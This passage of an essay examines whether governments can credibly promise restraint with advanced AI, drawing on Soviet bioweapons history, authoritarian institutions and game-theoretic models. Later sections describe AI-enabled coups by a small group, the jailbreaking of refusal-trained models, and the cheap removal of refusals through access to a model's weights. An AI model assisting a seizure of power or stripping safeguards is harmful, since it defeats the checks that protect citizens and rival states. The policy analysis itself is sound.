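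Britain proposed a treaty banning biological weapons, and the Soviet Union dropped its opposition in 1971. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, explains that American and Soviet negotiators removed the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification. The resulting Biological Weapons Convention banned developing, producing and stockpiling the weapons, but gave neither side a way to inspect the other.

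Soviet leaders approved a huge expansion of their own programme shortly before they signed the convention, and continued it for years afterwards.

| Date | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| August 1967 | Still has an offensive programme | A secret decree calls for preparations to match it |
| November 1969 | Nixon renounces biological weapons | Has a small, struggling programme |
| 1970 to mid-1971 | A double agent passes on false claims that secret work continues | A leading scientist urges the party to use new biology for weapons |
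| End of 1971 | Is destroying its stocks | The Central Committee approves a massive expansion |
| April 1972 | Signs the convention | Signs the convention |
| August 1972 | Is converting former weapons laboratories to cancer research | The health minister visits and complains that the tour is superficial |
| March 1975 | The convention takes effect | Continues the programme in violation of it |

The Soviet programme eventually included 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities. By 1990 it had tested 13 disease agents as weapons.

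### Why Moscow went ahead

Soviet distrust of Nixon's announcement is one possible explanation. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, calls it an important factor. The KGB, the Soviet security service, told scientists in secret laboratories that the United States was still developing biological weapons. Even if Soviet officials accepted that US government laboratories had closed, they could claim that private companies and universities had taken over the work, and the United States could not disprove this by destroying stockpiles in front of reporters.

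American openness may even have supplied evidence for the suspicion. In 1970 an American army journal published a doctor's article about possible weapons that would harm only certain ethnic groups. In the Soviet Union, such an article would nearly always have meant that the authorities approved of the idea. Zilinskas thinks Soviet officers probably read American publications the same way.

The American government also undermined its own message. The FBI and the US Army had been feeding the Soviet Union false information about chemical and biological research since 1965. After Nixon's announcement, they had a double agent claim that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

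Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas suggested in their 2012 history, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, that this deception may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet anthrax work, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later, Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists that the deception had not influenced the decision to violate the convention. Both claims could be right if the false messages increased the work on anthrax but Moscow would have built the larger programme anyway.

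Other motives seem enough to explain the decision. Yuri Ovchinnikov, the scientist who urged the party to act, wanted money for Soviet biology, which had fallen far behind the West. He reportedly said the party would not pay for ten new medicines but would fully support one weapon. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme, had to defend it against officers who thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. Nixon's announcement may have strengthened their case, so Smirnov had good reason to call the announcement a lie. Military planners also saw possible uses for the weapons against China and after a nuclear war with the United States.

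Zilinskas does not include distrust of Nixon among the six factors he lists behind the decision, though he includes scientists' claims that the Soviet Union had to match American efforts. He also lists the good chance of keeping the programme secret. A secret weapon would be more useful against a country that had stopped preparing the same weapon and did not expect an attack. Some Soviet leaders might therefore have wanted the programme even if they had believed Nixon completely.

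The August 1972 visit came months after the decision, so it cannot have been the cause. Soviet intelligence found no secret American programme in the next two decades, yet the Soviet programme continued. Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officials probably knew that the United States had really stopped, but would not necessarily have told everyone who made decisions. Disbelief therefore looks more like an argument that helped Smirnov and Ovchinnikov get their way than the main cause of the decision.

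The documents that could settle this are still secret. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* notes that Russia has made it a crime to reveal information about the old programme. The Central Committee papers that researchers have obtained date from 1986 to 1992, too late to show what leaders believed in 1971.

### How Chinese and Russian observers see American AI

The Soviet suspicion about companies and universities would be harder to answer for AI, because American companies build the most powerful systems. Xiao's 2025 dissertation, *Three papers on the international political economy of AI*, examined how the Chinese military reacted to AlphaGo, a program that beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go in 2016. Its maker, DeepMind, was a London company owned by Google's parent company. Xiao used more than 11,000 Chinese military publications to compare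 the actual trend in publications on AI with an estimate of the trend without AlphaGo, and found that the program's success led to a significant increase.

Patell and Guest quote Xiao's finding that Chinese military researchers "viewed private firms' capabilities as an extension of state capabilities". This suggests that limits on the US government alone would not fully reassure Beijing if American companies remained free to build the same capabilities. But the finding does not show that the researchers thought Washington controlled DeepMind, and some may have emphasised American progress to win funding, much as Ovchinnikov did.

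Recent Chinese concerns are also mainly about what American models can do. Beijing sees Mythos and other American models as potential offensive weapons, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in УНН's *Китай дедалі більше хвилюється щодо ШІ-моделі Mythos перед самітом Трампа і Сі* (2026). *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) describes similar worries about closed American models, which outsiders cannot examine as they can published ones. It adds that Chinese diplomats at the United Nations have called for caution with military AI, to avoid miscalculation and arms races. None of these concerns would disappear if the Pentagon strengthened its directive on autonomous weapons, which excludes cyber capabilities.

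China's official statements may not reflect what Beijing believes. In 2025 China tried to undermine American credibility in meetings with leaders from Asia, Africa and Latin America, according to USCC's *U.S. China Security and Foreign Affairs Year in Review* (2025), published by a commission that advises the US Congress. Chinese officials therefore have a reason to call the United States unreliable whether or not they think so, and America's recent treaty exits make the accusation easy to support.

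According to Zilinskas, Russia's government was still claiming in 2016 that American companies and universities had secretly taken over biological weapons work. It could make the same claim about AI companies if Washington promised restraint, and those companies' military contracts would make the claim more plausible.

Americans can misread China too. In January 2025 the Chinese military's newspaper published a full-page article on how artificial general intelligence might change war. *PLA Daily Translation Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2026) reports that a partial English translation took a year to appear and contained errors.

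### What inspectors could add

Russia in the 1990s shows why inspectors need access even when a government publicly admits a violation. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had run an illegal biological weapons programme, and promised to end it. American and European aid for converting civilian laboratories gave outsiders access to many of them and assurance that their work was legitimate. But Russia never gave its Western partners the access it had promised to the defence ministry's laboratories. Three of them remained closed, so outsiders could not tell whether weapons work continued there.

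AI would be harder to inspect than a laboratory. In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would need to see a state's military and commercial secrets to tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe suggest making military systems easier to distinguish, for example by running them on separate hardware.

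Domestic openness could make inspections more effective. Published budgets and contracts could help inspectors decide which data centres to visit, and court records could reveal which agencies use a model. Legally protected whistleblowers could tell inspectors if officials were showing them only harmless systems. But none of this would let a rival check a classified network that inspectors could not enter.

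Inspectors also cannot see what a future government will want. Patell and Guest show this with a simple model in which a government that sincerely promises restraint may later become aggressive. Let p be the chance of that change, V the rival's loss if it is attacked, and c its loss if it fights a preventive war now. The rival holds back only if p is no greater than c/V. If c is 10 and V is 100, the limit is 10 per cent. In the earlier example, each election had a 20 per cent chance of producing a president who would break the promise. That is twice the limit, so in this model the rival would not hold back even if inspectors had found nothing wrong.

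## Can an authoritarian state bind itself at home?

A rival that fears a democracy's next election might prefer a promise from a ruler who does not face one. But such a ruler usually controls the courts, the legislature and the press, so it is unclear who at home could hold him to his word. Political scientists who study dictatorships think that in some regimes other powerful members can, because they could remove him.

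### How a party can restrain its leader

Magaloni (2008), in *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, uses a game to describe the commitment problem dictators have with their own supporters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that controlling the state is worth 100. A powerful colleague can stay loyal or secretly build a faction, which would win him a fifth of that, less 5 in expenses. The dictator promises him 10 for staying loyal. But once he has stayed loyal, he is too weak to demand the reward, and the dictator gains by keeping everything. The colleague foresees this and builds the faction, which leaves him with 15 and the dictator with 80.

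A party that controls appointments can leave both the dictator and a colleague better off. If loyalty brings a 60 per cent chance of posts worth 30, the colleague expects 18 and stays loyal, and the dictator keeps about 82. This works only if the dictator gives up the power to choose who gets the posts, and if members expect the party to last. Magaloni thinks courts and legislatures cannot serve the same purpose, because they respond to whoever appoints them. Her data on autocracies from 1950 to 2000 show that party regimes outlasted military ones.

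Boix and Svolik (2013), in *The foundations of limited authoritarian government*, are more hopeful about legislatures and councils. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A ruler promises his allies a share of power and its rewards. They can enforce the promise only by threatening to rebel.
2. Because the regime governs in secret, allies who receive less than they expected cannot tell whether the ruler cheated or there was less to share.
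3. They may therefore rebel against an honest ruler or put up with a dishonest one.
4. A party committee, legislature or advisory council that meets regularly gives them better information, which protects an honest ruler and exposes a dishonest one sooner.
5. This lasts only while the allies could plausibly win a rebellion. If the ruler becomes too strong, the meetings may continue but no longer restrain him.

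*Investment without democracy* (Gehlbach and Keefer 2011) applies similar reasoning to investors, who fear that an autocrat will seize what they build. An established ruling party helps its members resist seizure together, so they can invest more safely. According to the paper's 2007 draft, changes in the Chinese Communist Party after Mao Zedong's death made its leaders' promises to party members credible, and these members then contributed a great deal to China's investment boom.

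Senior party members could protect a promise of AI restraint in the same way if they feared war more than their leader did. They would also need to learn about a planned attack before he ordered it.

### Do foreigners take autocrats' threats seriously?

In 2008 the political scientist Jessica Weeks extended this argument to audience costs, which scholars had mostly associated with elections. She argued that an autocrat's threats can be credible if powerful insiders are able and willing to remove him, if they disapprove of backing down, and if foreigners can see that he is at risk. Insiders can act more safely when the leader does not personally control the secret police and the top jobs. Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964 after securing the KGB's support, and nearly all of them kept their posts. Conspiring against Saddam Hussein, who controlled his own security services, was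 far more dangerous.

Weeks tested the idea on military disputes from 1946 to 1999. Like Schultz, she took it as a sign of credibility if targets seldom responded with force.

| Government making the threat | Who could punish the leader | Estimated chance that the target resists |
|---|---|---|
| Stable democracy | Voters and parliament | About 27% |
| Single-party regime | Party elite | About 27% |
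| Monarchy run by a ruling family | Relatives in high office | About 27% |
| Military regime | Fellow officers | About 37% |
| New democracy | Voters, under untested rules | 44% |
| Personalist regime, dominated by one leader | Hardly anyone | 48% |

The gap between democracies and military regimes could be due to chance, but the gap between democracies and personalist regimes is probably not. Earlier studies found a democratic advantage partly because they grouped all autocracies together.

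Downes and Sechser's objection that such datasets contain few real threats applies here too. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* also finds that a free press and rules for appointing or removing leaders affect the size of audience costs, and autocracies rarely have a free press. Most importantly, the results concern threats rather than promises, and a party elite that would remove a leader for looking weak might praise him for a successful AI attack.

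### Protests as a signal

Chinese nationalists sometimes demonstrate against foreign countries, and the government can allow or stop them. In *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, Weiss (2013) argues that foreigners can learn from its choice, because protests could turn against the government and are hard to suppress. In May 1999, after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the authorities let crowds besiege the US embassy in Beijing. In April 2001, after a Chinese fighter and an American spy plane collided, they kept protesters off the streets.

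Allowing protests signals determination because it makes giving way harder for the government. Suppressing them is more relevant to a promise of restraint. According to ChinaFile's *Powerful Patriots*, a summary of Weiss's later book, suppression shows that the government will spend political capital at home for the sake of cooperation abroad. But this reassurance applies to one crisis and does not bind the government in the next. Foreigners would also learn less from suppression if better surveillance made protests easy to prevent.

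The Chinese public seems more likely to punish weakness than aggression. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* reports two survey experiments in China in which people disapproved more of inaction after an explicit threat to use force, but approved of vague threats that were not carried out.

### Insiders, outsiders and weak rulers

These parties do not protect any promises to foreigners. In Gehlbach and Keefer's model, party members can see when the ruler robs one of their own, but when he robs an outsider, nobody else can see it. They stress in their 2007 draft that the mechanism must "protect the party elite but not outsiders". They also quote Lenin, who in 1921 wanted to divide information into an unofficial kind for the leaders of the Communist International and an official kind for everybody, which is the kind a foreign government gets.

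The institutions may also fail to restrain anyone. Anne Meng reports in *Constraining Dictatorship* that between 1946 and 2008 autocracies had a ruling party 87 per cent of the time, a legislature 85 per cent of the time and a constitution 93 per cent of the time. Guinea under Sékou Touré had all three, as well as regular elections. When he died in 1984, soldiers seized power, disbanded the party and abolished the constitution. Tanzania had similar institutions, but its constitution limited presidents to two terms and named the vice president as successor, and its ruling party is still in power. In *Accessing the State*, Meng reports that almost half of the ruling parties in dominant-party regimes did not survive their founder's death or departure.

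A leader who can create an institution can usually dismantle it, so Meng thinks that rules bind a dictator only if they give somebody else real power, for example by putting a rival in charge of the defence ministry. Leaders seldom give up such power willingly. Meng argues in the chapter *Why Do Leaders Institutionalize?* that they accept these limits when they enter office weak and need other elites' support. The restraint a foreign government sees in an autocrat may therefore come from weakness, and could disappear as he gains strength.

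Meng, Paine and Powell (2022) argue in *Authoritarian Power Sharing* that where institutions are weak, allies need some force of their own to hold the ruler to a deal, but they could use the same force to overthrow him. A ruler who fears a coup therefore has good reason not to let his generals keep that force.

### The end of China's term limits

After Mao, China's leaders tried to prevent one-man rule. In its 1981 verdict on the Mao years, the Communist Party admitted that the relevant laws had existed but "lacked due authority" (quoted in Svolik 2012, *When and Why Institutions Contribute to Authoritarian Stability*). The 1982 constitution limited the president to two consecutive five-year terms. Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao both gave up the presidency after two terms, and under them the party's top committee made major decisions more collectively than under Mao.

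On 25 February 2018, state media published a proposal to remove the presidential term limit. The National People's Congress, China's legislature, approved it two weeks later, on 11 March, by 2,958 votes to 2. By comparison, Japan took 31 months from the first clear warning to remove its ban on fighting for allies. Xi Jinping took a third term as party leader in 2022 and as president in 2023.

China's written term limit covered the presidency, which is largely ceremonial. No law limited how long one person could hold the most powerful posts, those of party leader and chair of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Tenure was limited mainly by custom and the balance of power among senior leaders, and when that balance shifted, the legislature removed the written limit. Egorov and Sonin (2024) write that China has "eliminated restrictions on the paramount leader's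 power".

Weeks's data end in 1999, so they do not show how she would classify China now. Xi has since gained much more control over appointments. In October 2025 the party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission whom Xi had promoted. A leader who can dismiss the generals best placed to resist him looks closer to the personalist type. Weeks's evidence suggests this would make his threats less credible. Fewer people would also be able to stop an AI attack.

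### Hong Kong's guarantees

China's promises about Hong Kong had more legal protection than most promises to a foreign state. China promised in the Sino-British Joint Declaration, a 1984 treaty with Britain, that the city would keep its freedoms, its legal system and a high degree of autonomy for 50 years after the handover in 1997. China's legislature put these guarantees into a national statute, the Basic Law, in 1990.

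On 30 June 2020, after mass protests the year before, the Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress passed a national security law for Hong Kong, bypassing the city's own legislature. The government published the text only as it took effect, late that night. The law overrides conflicting local laws, and the Standing Committee has the final say on what it means. In March 2021 the National People's Congress voted 2,895 to 0 to change the city's election system. Voters now directly elect 20 of 90 legislators, down from 35 of 70.

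Beijing could do this without repealing the Basic Law, because it already let the Standing Committee interpret it and add certain national laws. China maintains that the security law restored order, respects the city's autonomy and is an internal matter. In March 2021, Britain declared that China was in continuing breach of the treaty. Britain opened a route to citizenship for many Hong Kong residents, and the United States imposed sanctions on officials, but neither step reversed the changes.

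Hong Kong is discouraging evidence about whether a Chinese statute can make a promise to foreigners more reliable. AI restraint differs in an important way, because a nuclear-armed rival could retaliate against an attack, whereas Britain could do little to protect people in a city that China governed.

### Sixty years of no first use

China has kept another promise for much longer. On 16 October 1964, the day of its first nuclear test, it declared that it would never be the first to use nuclear weapons, at any time or under any circumstances. No court or outside body enforces this pledge, but every Chinese leader since Mao has maintained it.

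Self-interest probably explains most of why China has kept its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. For decades it had few of them, so using one first against the United States or the Soviet Union would have invited its own destruction. The pledge also suited a small, relatively cheap force. China stored most warheads apart from their missiles, which reduced the risk that an officer might launch one without orders. The Communist Party had reason to like that, since it was determined to control its army. Abandoning the pledge now would alarm China's neighbours, and China would lose a favourite argument against American nuclear policy.

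Decades of keeping a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first are weaker evidence that the pledge binds than they may seem, because no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, including the United States, which has never made such a pledge. The Soviet Union made one in 1982, but Warsaw Pact exercise plans that later emerged from East German archives included early nuclear strikes. Russia dropped the pledge in 1993.

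China's practice of storing its nuclear warheads apart from its missiles was better evidence that it would not strike first than its pledge was, because a force that needs hours or days to prepare is badly suited to a surprise attack. That evidence is weakening, since China had about 600 warheads in early 2025 by outside estimates and may now keep some of them on missiles in peacetime. The pledge has been credible, but domestic law did little to make it so. A similar pledge on AI would need to be backed by a practice that outsiders can observe, as the separate storage of warheads was.

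### Treaties and military AI in Chinese law

On paper, China's rules on leaving treaties are stricter than American practice. The constitution gives the Standing Committee the power to decide on both ratifying and ending important treaties, much as Harold Koh's mirror principle would require. But the party decides who sits on the committee. Members have occasionally shown some independence on domestic matters. In 1999, for example, a change to the highways law fell one vote short, though it passed six months later. It is still hard to imagine the members keeping China in an AI treaty that its leader wanted to leave.

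China's main public laws on data and AI largely do not cover the military. The Data Security Law of 2021 lets the Central Military Commission write the rules for military data, and the 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services for the public. Neither would forbid an AI attack on another country's air defences. The commission can issue regulations to the armed forces without publishing them, so stricter internal rules may exist, but a foreign government could not rely on rules it had never seen.

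In a 2021 position paper for UN arms talks, China urged states not to seek absolute military advantage through AI, which comes closer to a promise of AI restraint than anything in the Pentagon's directive. China also joined the United States in the Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons, and the preamble to its constitution commits it to mutual non-aggression. But Chinese courts cannot strike down a law or halt a military operation for violating the constitution.

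### A long reign or a series of elections

The longer a ruler expects to stay in power, the more they lose by ending cooperation with a rival. Suppose cooperation is worth 1 a year to a leader, and cheating brings 6 at once but ends the cooperation. A ruler who expects ten more years in power would lose 10 by cheating and so keeps the promise, while a president with three years left would lose only 3 and so breaks it, unless institutions or voters add a penalty.

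That favours the autocrat when the rival can punish a broken promise, as in a deal where both sides limit their AI systems and either could drop its limits if the other cheated. He can also act on such a deal without waiting for a legislature.

If the breach leaves the rival unable to retaliate, a long horizon instead makes breaking the agreement more attractive. Suppose dominating the rival would be worth 3 a year instead of 1, and the attempt would bring a one-time loss of 10. The ruler attacks because he gains an extra 20 over ten years, while the president does not because the extra 6 he gains over three years is less than the loss. A ruler who thinks in decades can therefore be a reliable partner in an arms control agreement and still be more dangerous than a short-term leader once he has a decisive advantage.

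A long time horizon also changes what a government is willing to sign. *Thinking Ahead* (Blake 2013), a study of investment treaties, explains that governments give up some freedom of action to make a commitment credible. An elected leader passes much of that loss on to successors, but a ruler who expects to stay in power will bear it himself, so he may prefer a less restrictive agreement.

A democracy's promise is more believable when it has to outlast the leader who made it and when breaking it would require public steps, such as repealing a statute. America's withdrawals from treaties show how much this advantage depends on the promise's legal form. An autocrat's promise may last only as long as he stays in power, and outsiders don't know how long that will be. Meng classifies 44 per cent of autocratic leadership changes between 1946 and 2008 as not peaceful. Xi turned 73 in June 2026,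 and no term limit requires the party congress due in 2027 to replace him.

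## Do domestic limits hold as one state's AI lead grows?

As a state's AI lead grows, the state has more to gain from breaking a promise of restraint, whatever its form of government. Its courts, laws and elections may stay as they are, or AI may weaken them. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if AI made doing so easy.

### Why paying in advance proves little

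One obstacle is what Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. Rivals can see how the United States behaves while other countries can still resist it, but they need to know how it would behave once those countries no longer could. A financial penalty that looks severe today might also seem trivial to a country that AI had made many times richer.

Intentions can change too, as in the earlier model of a sincere government that later turns aggressive. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. It may get worse as the lead grows, because leaders may become more aggressive once domination looks achievable. No official has held such an advantage, so even a long record of restraint is limited evidence of how an official would use one.

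Patell and Guest show that a government cannot prove its restraint by accepting a large loss at the start. Such a loss can make a threat more believable, because a state that cares a lot about a dispute will accept a larger loss than one that is bluffing. To see why this fails for restraint, suppose the leading state would lose 20 in a preventive war, and using a decisive lead against the rival would be worth 100 to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one. The restrained government would accept a loss of up to 20 to avoid the war. The aggressive one would accept up to 120, because avoiding the war also preserves its chance to gain 100. It would therefore accept any loss that the restrained government would, and the rival would learn nothing about the government's intentions.

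If the penalty instead applies only after an attack and is larger than 100, even an aggressive government does better by keeping its promise, so the rival no longer needs to know which kind of government it faces. But domestic institutions would have to impose a penalty that large, and the evidence on audience costs gives little reason to expect voters to do so.

Patell and Guest suggest a more speculative penalty that would not depend on voters or judges. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control, use them remotely, and forfeit them if it attacked. But the host country might have to destroy the chips quickly, because a state strong enough to overpower its rival might also be able to retake them.

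### How much blocking would be enough?

In the earlier test, a leader keeps a promise when (1 − b) × g < c, where b is the chance that institutions block a breach, g is the gain from a successful breach, and c is the expected cost of trying. Suppose AI raises g from 15 in the earlier example to 100, while c stays at 10. The promise then holds only if b is above 0.9, which means institutions must block more than 90 per cent of attempts. If b stayed at the earlier 0.5, c would have to exceed 50.

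All these numbers are illustrative, but they show how quickly the requirement rises, especially if c also falls.

| Gain from a successful breach (g) | Blocking needed if c = 10 | Blocking needed if c = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | More than 33% | More than 67% |
| 50 | More than 80% | More than 90% |
| 100 | More than 90% | More than 95% |
| 1,000 | More than 99% | More than 99.5% |

If the rival has nuclear weapons, the gain may never become that large relative to the cost. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to let a state destroy all of a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons or build a perfect defence against them. Nobody could test such an attack under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect its systems from outside networks. If Fearon is right, the fear of nuclear retaliation would keep the cost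 high even if voters and courts did nothing. Countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed protector could not rely on this deterrent, and even a nuclear-armed rival might start a preventive war if its leaders believed AI could make such an attack or defence possible.

### How much trust does the rival need?

A rival can have reason to wait even if it is much less than 90 per cent confident that the promise will be kept. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that attacking now is worth 0.25 to the rival, a kept promise 0.5 and a broken one 0. If the rival thinks the probability that the promise will be kept is q, waiting is worth 0.5 × q. Waiting is therefore at least as good as attacking once q reaches 50 per cent.

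The rival makes the same comparison in the model described earlier, where it would tolerate only a 10 per cent chance of aggression. It tolerates more risk here because war would be half as bad for it as a broken promise, rather than a tenth as bad. If attacking now were worth 0.4, the rival would need to be 80 per cent confident before it held back.

Domestic institutions need to supply only part of this confidence. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that no future government of the leading state will want to break the promise. Institutions then need to stop only about one in six attempted breaches to raise the rival's confidence that the promise will hold to 50 per cent (0.4 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.5). An institution far too weak to deter an aggressive president could therefore still prevent a war.

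Waiting is also more attractive to the rival if it doubts that the lead will ever become decisive. If it sees only an even chance of that, waiting is worth 0.25 even if the leading state would certainly exploit a decisive lead. Patell and Guest think such uncertainty is realistic and makes restraint easier to demonstrate than in the worst case. They add that the rival may need to trust the promise only until it catches up or finds another form of protection.

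A growing lead can also keep the peace without increasing trust. If the rival's chance of winning a war falls until attacking is worth only 0.1, it will hold back even if it thinks the promise has just a 20 per cent chance of surviving. By then, it may have no better option because it waited too long.

### Fewer people who could refuse

Much of b, which earlier sections attributed to courts, legislators and officials, comes from the number of people an operation needs. Suppose each person has a 5 per cent chance of refusing or leaking in a way that stops the operation, and each decides independently. With 45 people, the chance that somebody stops it is about 90 per cent. If AI does most of the work and only five people remain, the chance falls to about 23 per cent. With c at 10, the promise would then hold only until the gain reached about 13. In practice b could fall further, because a president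 can find five loyal people more easily than 45.

In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) expect AI to weaken several checks of this kind. Officials sometimes refuse orders because of their own morals or because a later government might prosecute them. AI systems would not refuse unless somebody designed them to. Officials also leak, as they did about American abuses at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, whereas the government would build its AI systems to keep secrets. An AI system might also act without revealing that it worked for the government, making it harder to establish who was responsible and so lowering c.

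Speed could remove other checks. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, imagines a foreign military AI probing the American electricity grid early one morning. An American system detects it within milliseconds and chooses to counterattack under rules that officials approved in advance. Three minutes later it has taken the other country's air defences offline. The president hears about it over breakfast, and congressional leaders learn of it from the news later that day. A law that only restricted presidential orders would not cover this counterattack, because the president never made the decision.

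AI could also give a president closer control over the rest of the government. Millions of federal employees have their own views, and presidents cannot supervise them all. Rozenshtein suggests that the White House could train a model on a president's speeches and orders, then use it to check memos and recommendations throughout the executive branch. This would make it much easier to notice an official quietly delaying a doubtful order.

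*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, considers the more extreme danger that a small group could use AI to seize power. Leaders have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate in a coup, and AI systems loyal to one person could replace many of them. A successful coup would leave a rival state with no independent courts or legislature to rely on, even if every statute on AI remained in force.

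None of this has to happen, since governments could keep people in important roles. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter suggest designing government AI to report automatically to Congress or comply with court orders, which could make some abuses harder to hide than they are today. But Congress would probably have to require such features, since an executive has little reason to adopt them.

### Changes to American institutions

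Patell and Guest propose several changes that the United States could make with existing technology.

- The president could appoint people with a record of restraint to senior military and political posts.
- Agencies could publish rules for how their AI systems should behave, limit access to versions without those rules, and audit any decision to remove them.
- The Pentagon could declare that it would use weapons developed with AI in its secret programmes only in response to aggression. The official in charge of defence policy, who helps oversee those programmes, could also take part in talks with rivals.
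- Congress could set a fixed deadline for reporting covert actions and require the president to consult it before using force.

Most of these measures would do little to restrain an aggressive president, who chooses the appointees, can change the Pentagon's policy, and can consult Congress without getting its agreement. Patell and Guest accept that no single measure is likely to be enough, but think several together might be. Together, the measures are more likely to meet the rival's test than the leader's, because they could raise a rival's confidence from 40 to 50 per cent while still blocking far fewer than nine attempts in ten.

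### AI systems that refuse illegal orders

If AI replaces people who might refuse an illegal order, one remedy is to build AI that refuses too. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents in government should serve their users loyally but decline to break the law. Older proposals involved translating a few rules into code. Modern systems can read statutes and court rulings directly, so developers could train them to follow a broad range of laws.

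A treaty may reassure a foreign state better than a domestic statute. Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, suggest that two governments could agree on a treaty and build their AI agents to refuse any instruction that would violate it. The promise would then not depend on either government's continued goodwill, and it might require less intrusive inspection of what each government asked its systems to do.

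Treaty-following AI systems could solve another problem that AI creates. If a government's AI agents are willing to break a treaty whenever that seems useful to the government, they may do so without an order. The other side could not easily tell such a violation from one that the government had ordered and was denying. Even a sincere government would therefore struggle to make a believable promise unless it could show that its agents would keep it.

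The proposal depends on controlling AI behaviour much more reliably than anyone can today. Users have often persuaded models to do things that developers trained them to refuse. Forty-five officials might each separately refuse a president's order, but copies of one model tend to share the same weaknesses, so a trick that works on one copy will probably work on all of them.

A rival would also have to check which AI systems the leading state was using. Patell and Guest note that anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply remove its refusals. The rival would need to know that nobody had done this, and that no unrestricted system was running in a secret data centre. A model that obeyed the treaty might also help to build a successor that did not, or do ordinary scientific research that the military later turned into a weapon. Making the limits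 permanent across generations of AI could prevent noncompliant successors, but would also make mistakes in the original rules very hard to correct.

Even an AI system that obeys the law perfectly could launch an attack that the law doesn't forbid. Current American rules on military AI would allow the covert attack on a rival's air defences described earlier, so a system that followed only those rules could carry it out. A treaty could ban the attack, but the system would still have to decide whether an exception for self-defence applied. Its operators could show it false evidence of an attack, while the rival could try to hide a real attack so that the system refused to respond.

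The system would also need a way to interpret the law. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, ask whether it should follow a law's literal wording or its purpose. One option they discuss is to predict what a court would decide. That would be difficult for an attack abroad, because American judges usually avoid ruling on such cases. If the system relied on the executive's legal opinions instead, it would repeat the arguments that let presidents escape earlier statutes.

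The political obstacles may be just as serious. The Pentagon has already been in a dispute with Anthropic over limits in a contract, and it would probably object even more to a weapon that could refuse an order from the president. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues expect foreign competition to push governments towards using AI agents. A government that adopts them in a hurry is unlikely to wait for reliable legal safeguards.

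### Restraint after victory

The political scientist G. John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001), which compares the settlements that followed major wars, gives some reason to be less pessimistic about powerful states. He argues that a victorious state can gain by limiting its own power, because weaker states then cooperate willingly, which is easier for the leader than coercing them. The arrangement may also survive after the leader's advantage has shrunk.

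The United States is Ikenberry's strongest case. In 1945 it had roughly half of the world's manufacturing, yet over the next few years it joined institutions such as NATO and the International Monetary Fund that gave other countries some influence over its decisions. He thinks democracies are especially good at this kind of restraint, partly because of the openness that Lipson stressed and partly because foreign governments can lobby a democracy's officials.

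Randall Schweller replied in *The Problem of International Order Revisited* (2001) that Ikenberry gives institutions too much credit. Schweller argues that fear of the Soviet Union explains much of the cooperation between Western states, and that the institutions did little to restrain the United States when important interests were at stake. In 1971, for example, President Nixon stopped honoring the US promise to exchange dollars for gold, without consulting the allies whose currencies depended on it.

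The Soviet collapse in 1991 allows a rough test, because it removed the common enemy and increased America's lead. NATO survived and grew, which favours Ikenberry. But the United States also left the ABM Treaty and invaded Iraq over French and German objections, which is closer to what Schweller would expect. Even Ikenberry's account offers limited comfort to a rival worried about AI, since the institutions mostly tied the United States to its allies. The Soviet Union, which had the most to fear from American power, was outside NATO and never became a full member of the International Monetary Fund.

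### Four years with the only atomic bombs

The closest precedent for a decisive lead in a new technology is probably the period from 1945 to August 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs. It did not use them against the Soviet Union, although some Americans argued for a preventive war. When the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin in 1948, President Truman supplied the city by air instead of trying to break the blockade by force.

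Domestic law explains little of this restraint. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put the bombs under a civilian commission, and in July 1948 Truman refused to transfer them to the military. Civilian custody made it harder for a general to use a bomb without permission, but the Act let the president order a transfer whenever he thought national defence required it. A government policy paper that September left the decision on using the bomb to the president and advised against making that decision in advance.

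Truman had other reasons to hold back. He regarded the bomb as a terrible weapon that killed women and children. The United States also had only 13 bombs in mid-1947, none of them assembled, and the Soviet army might have answered an attack by overrunning Western Europe. The monopoly was much less than a decisive strategic advantage, so Truman's restraint does not show what a president would do with one. He did apply some pressure during the Berlin crisis by sending B-29s, the type of bomber that had attacked Hiroshima, to Britain, although these planes could not carry atomic bombs.

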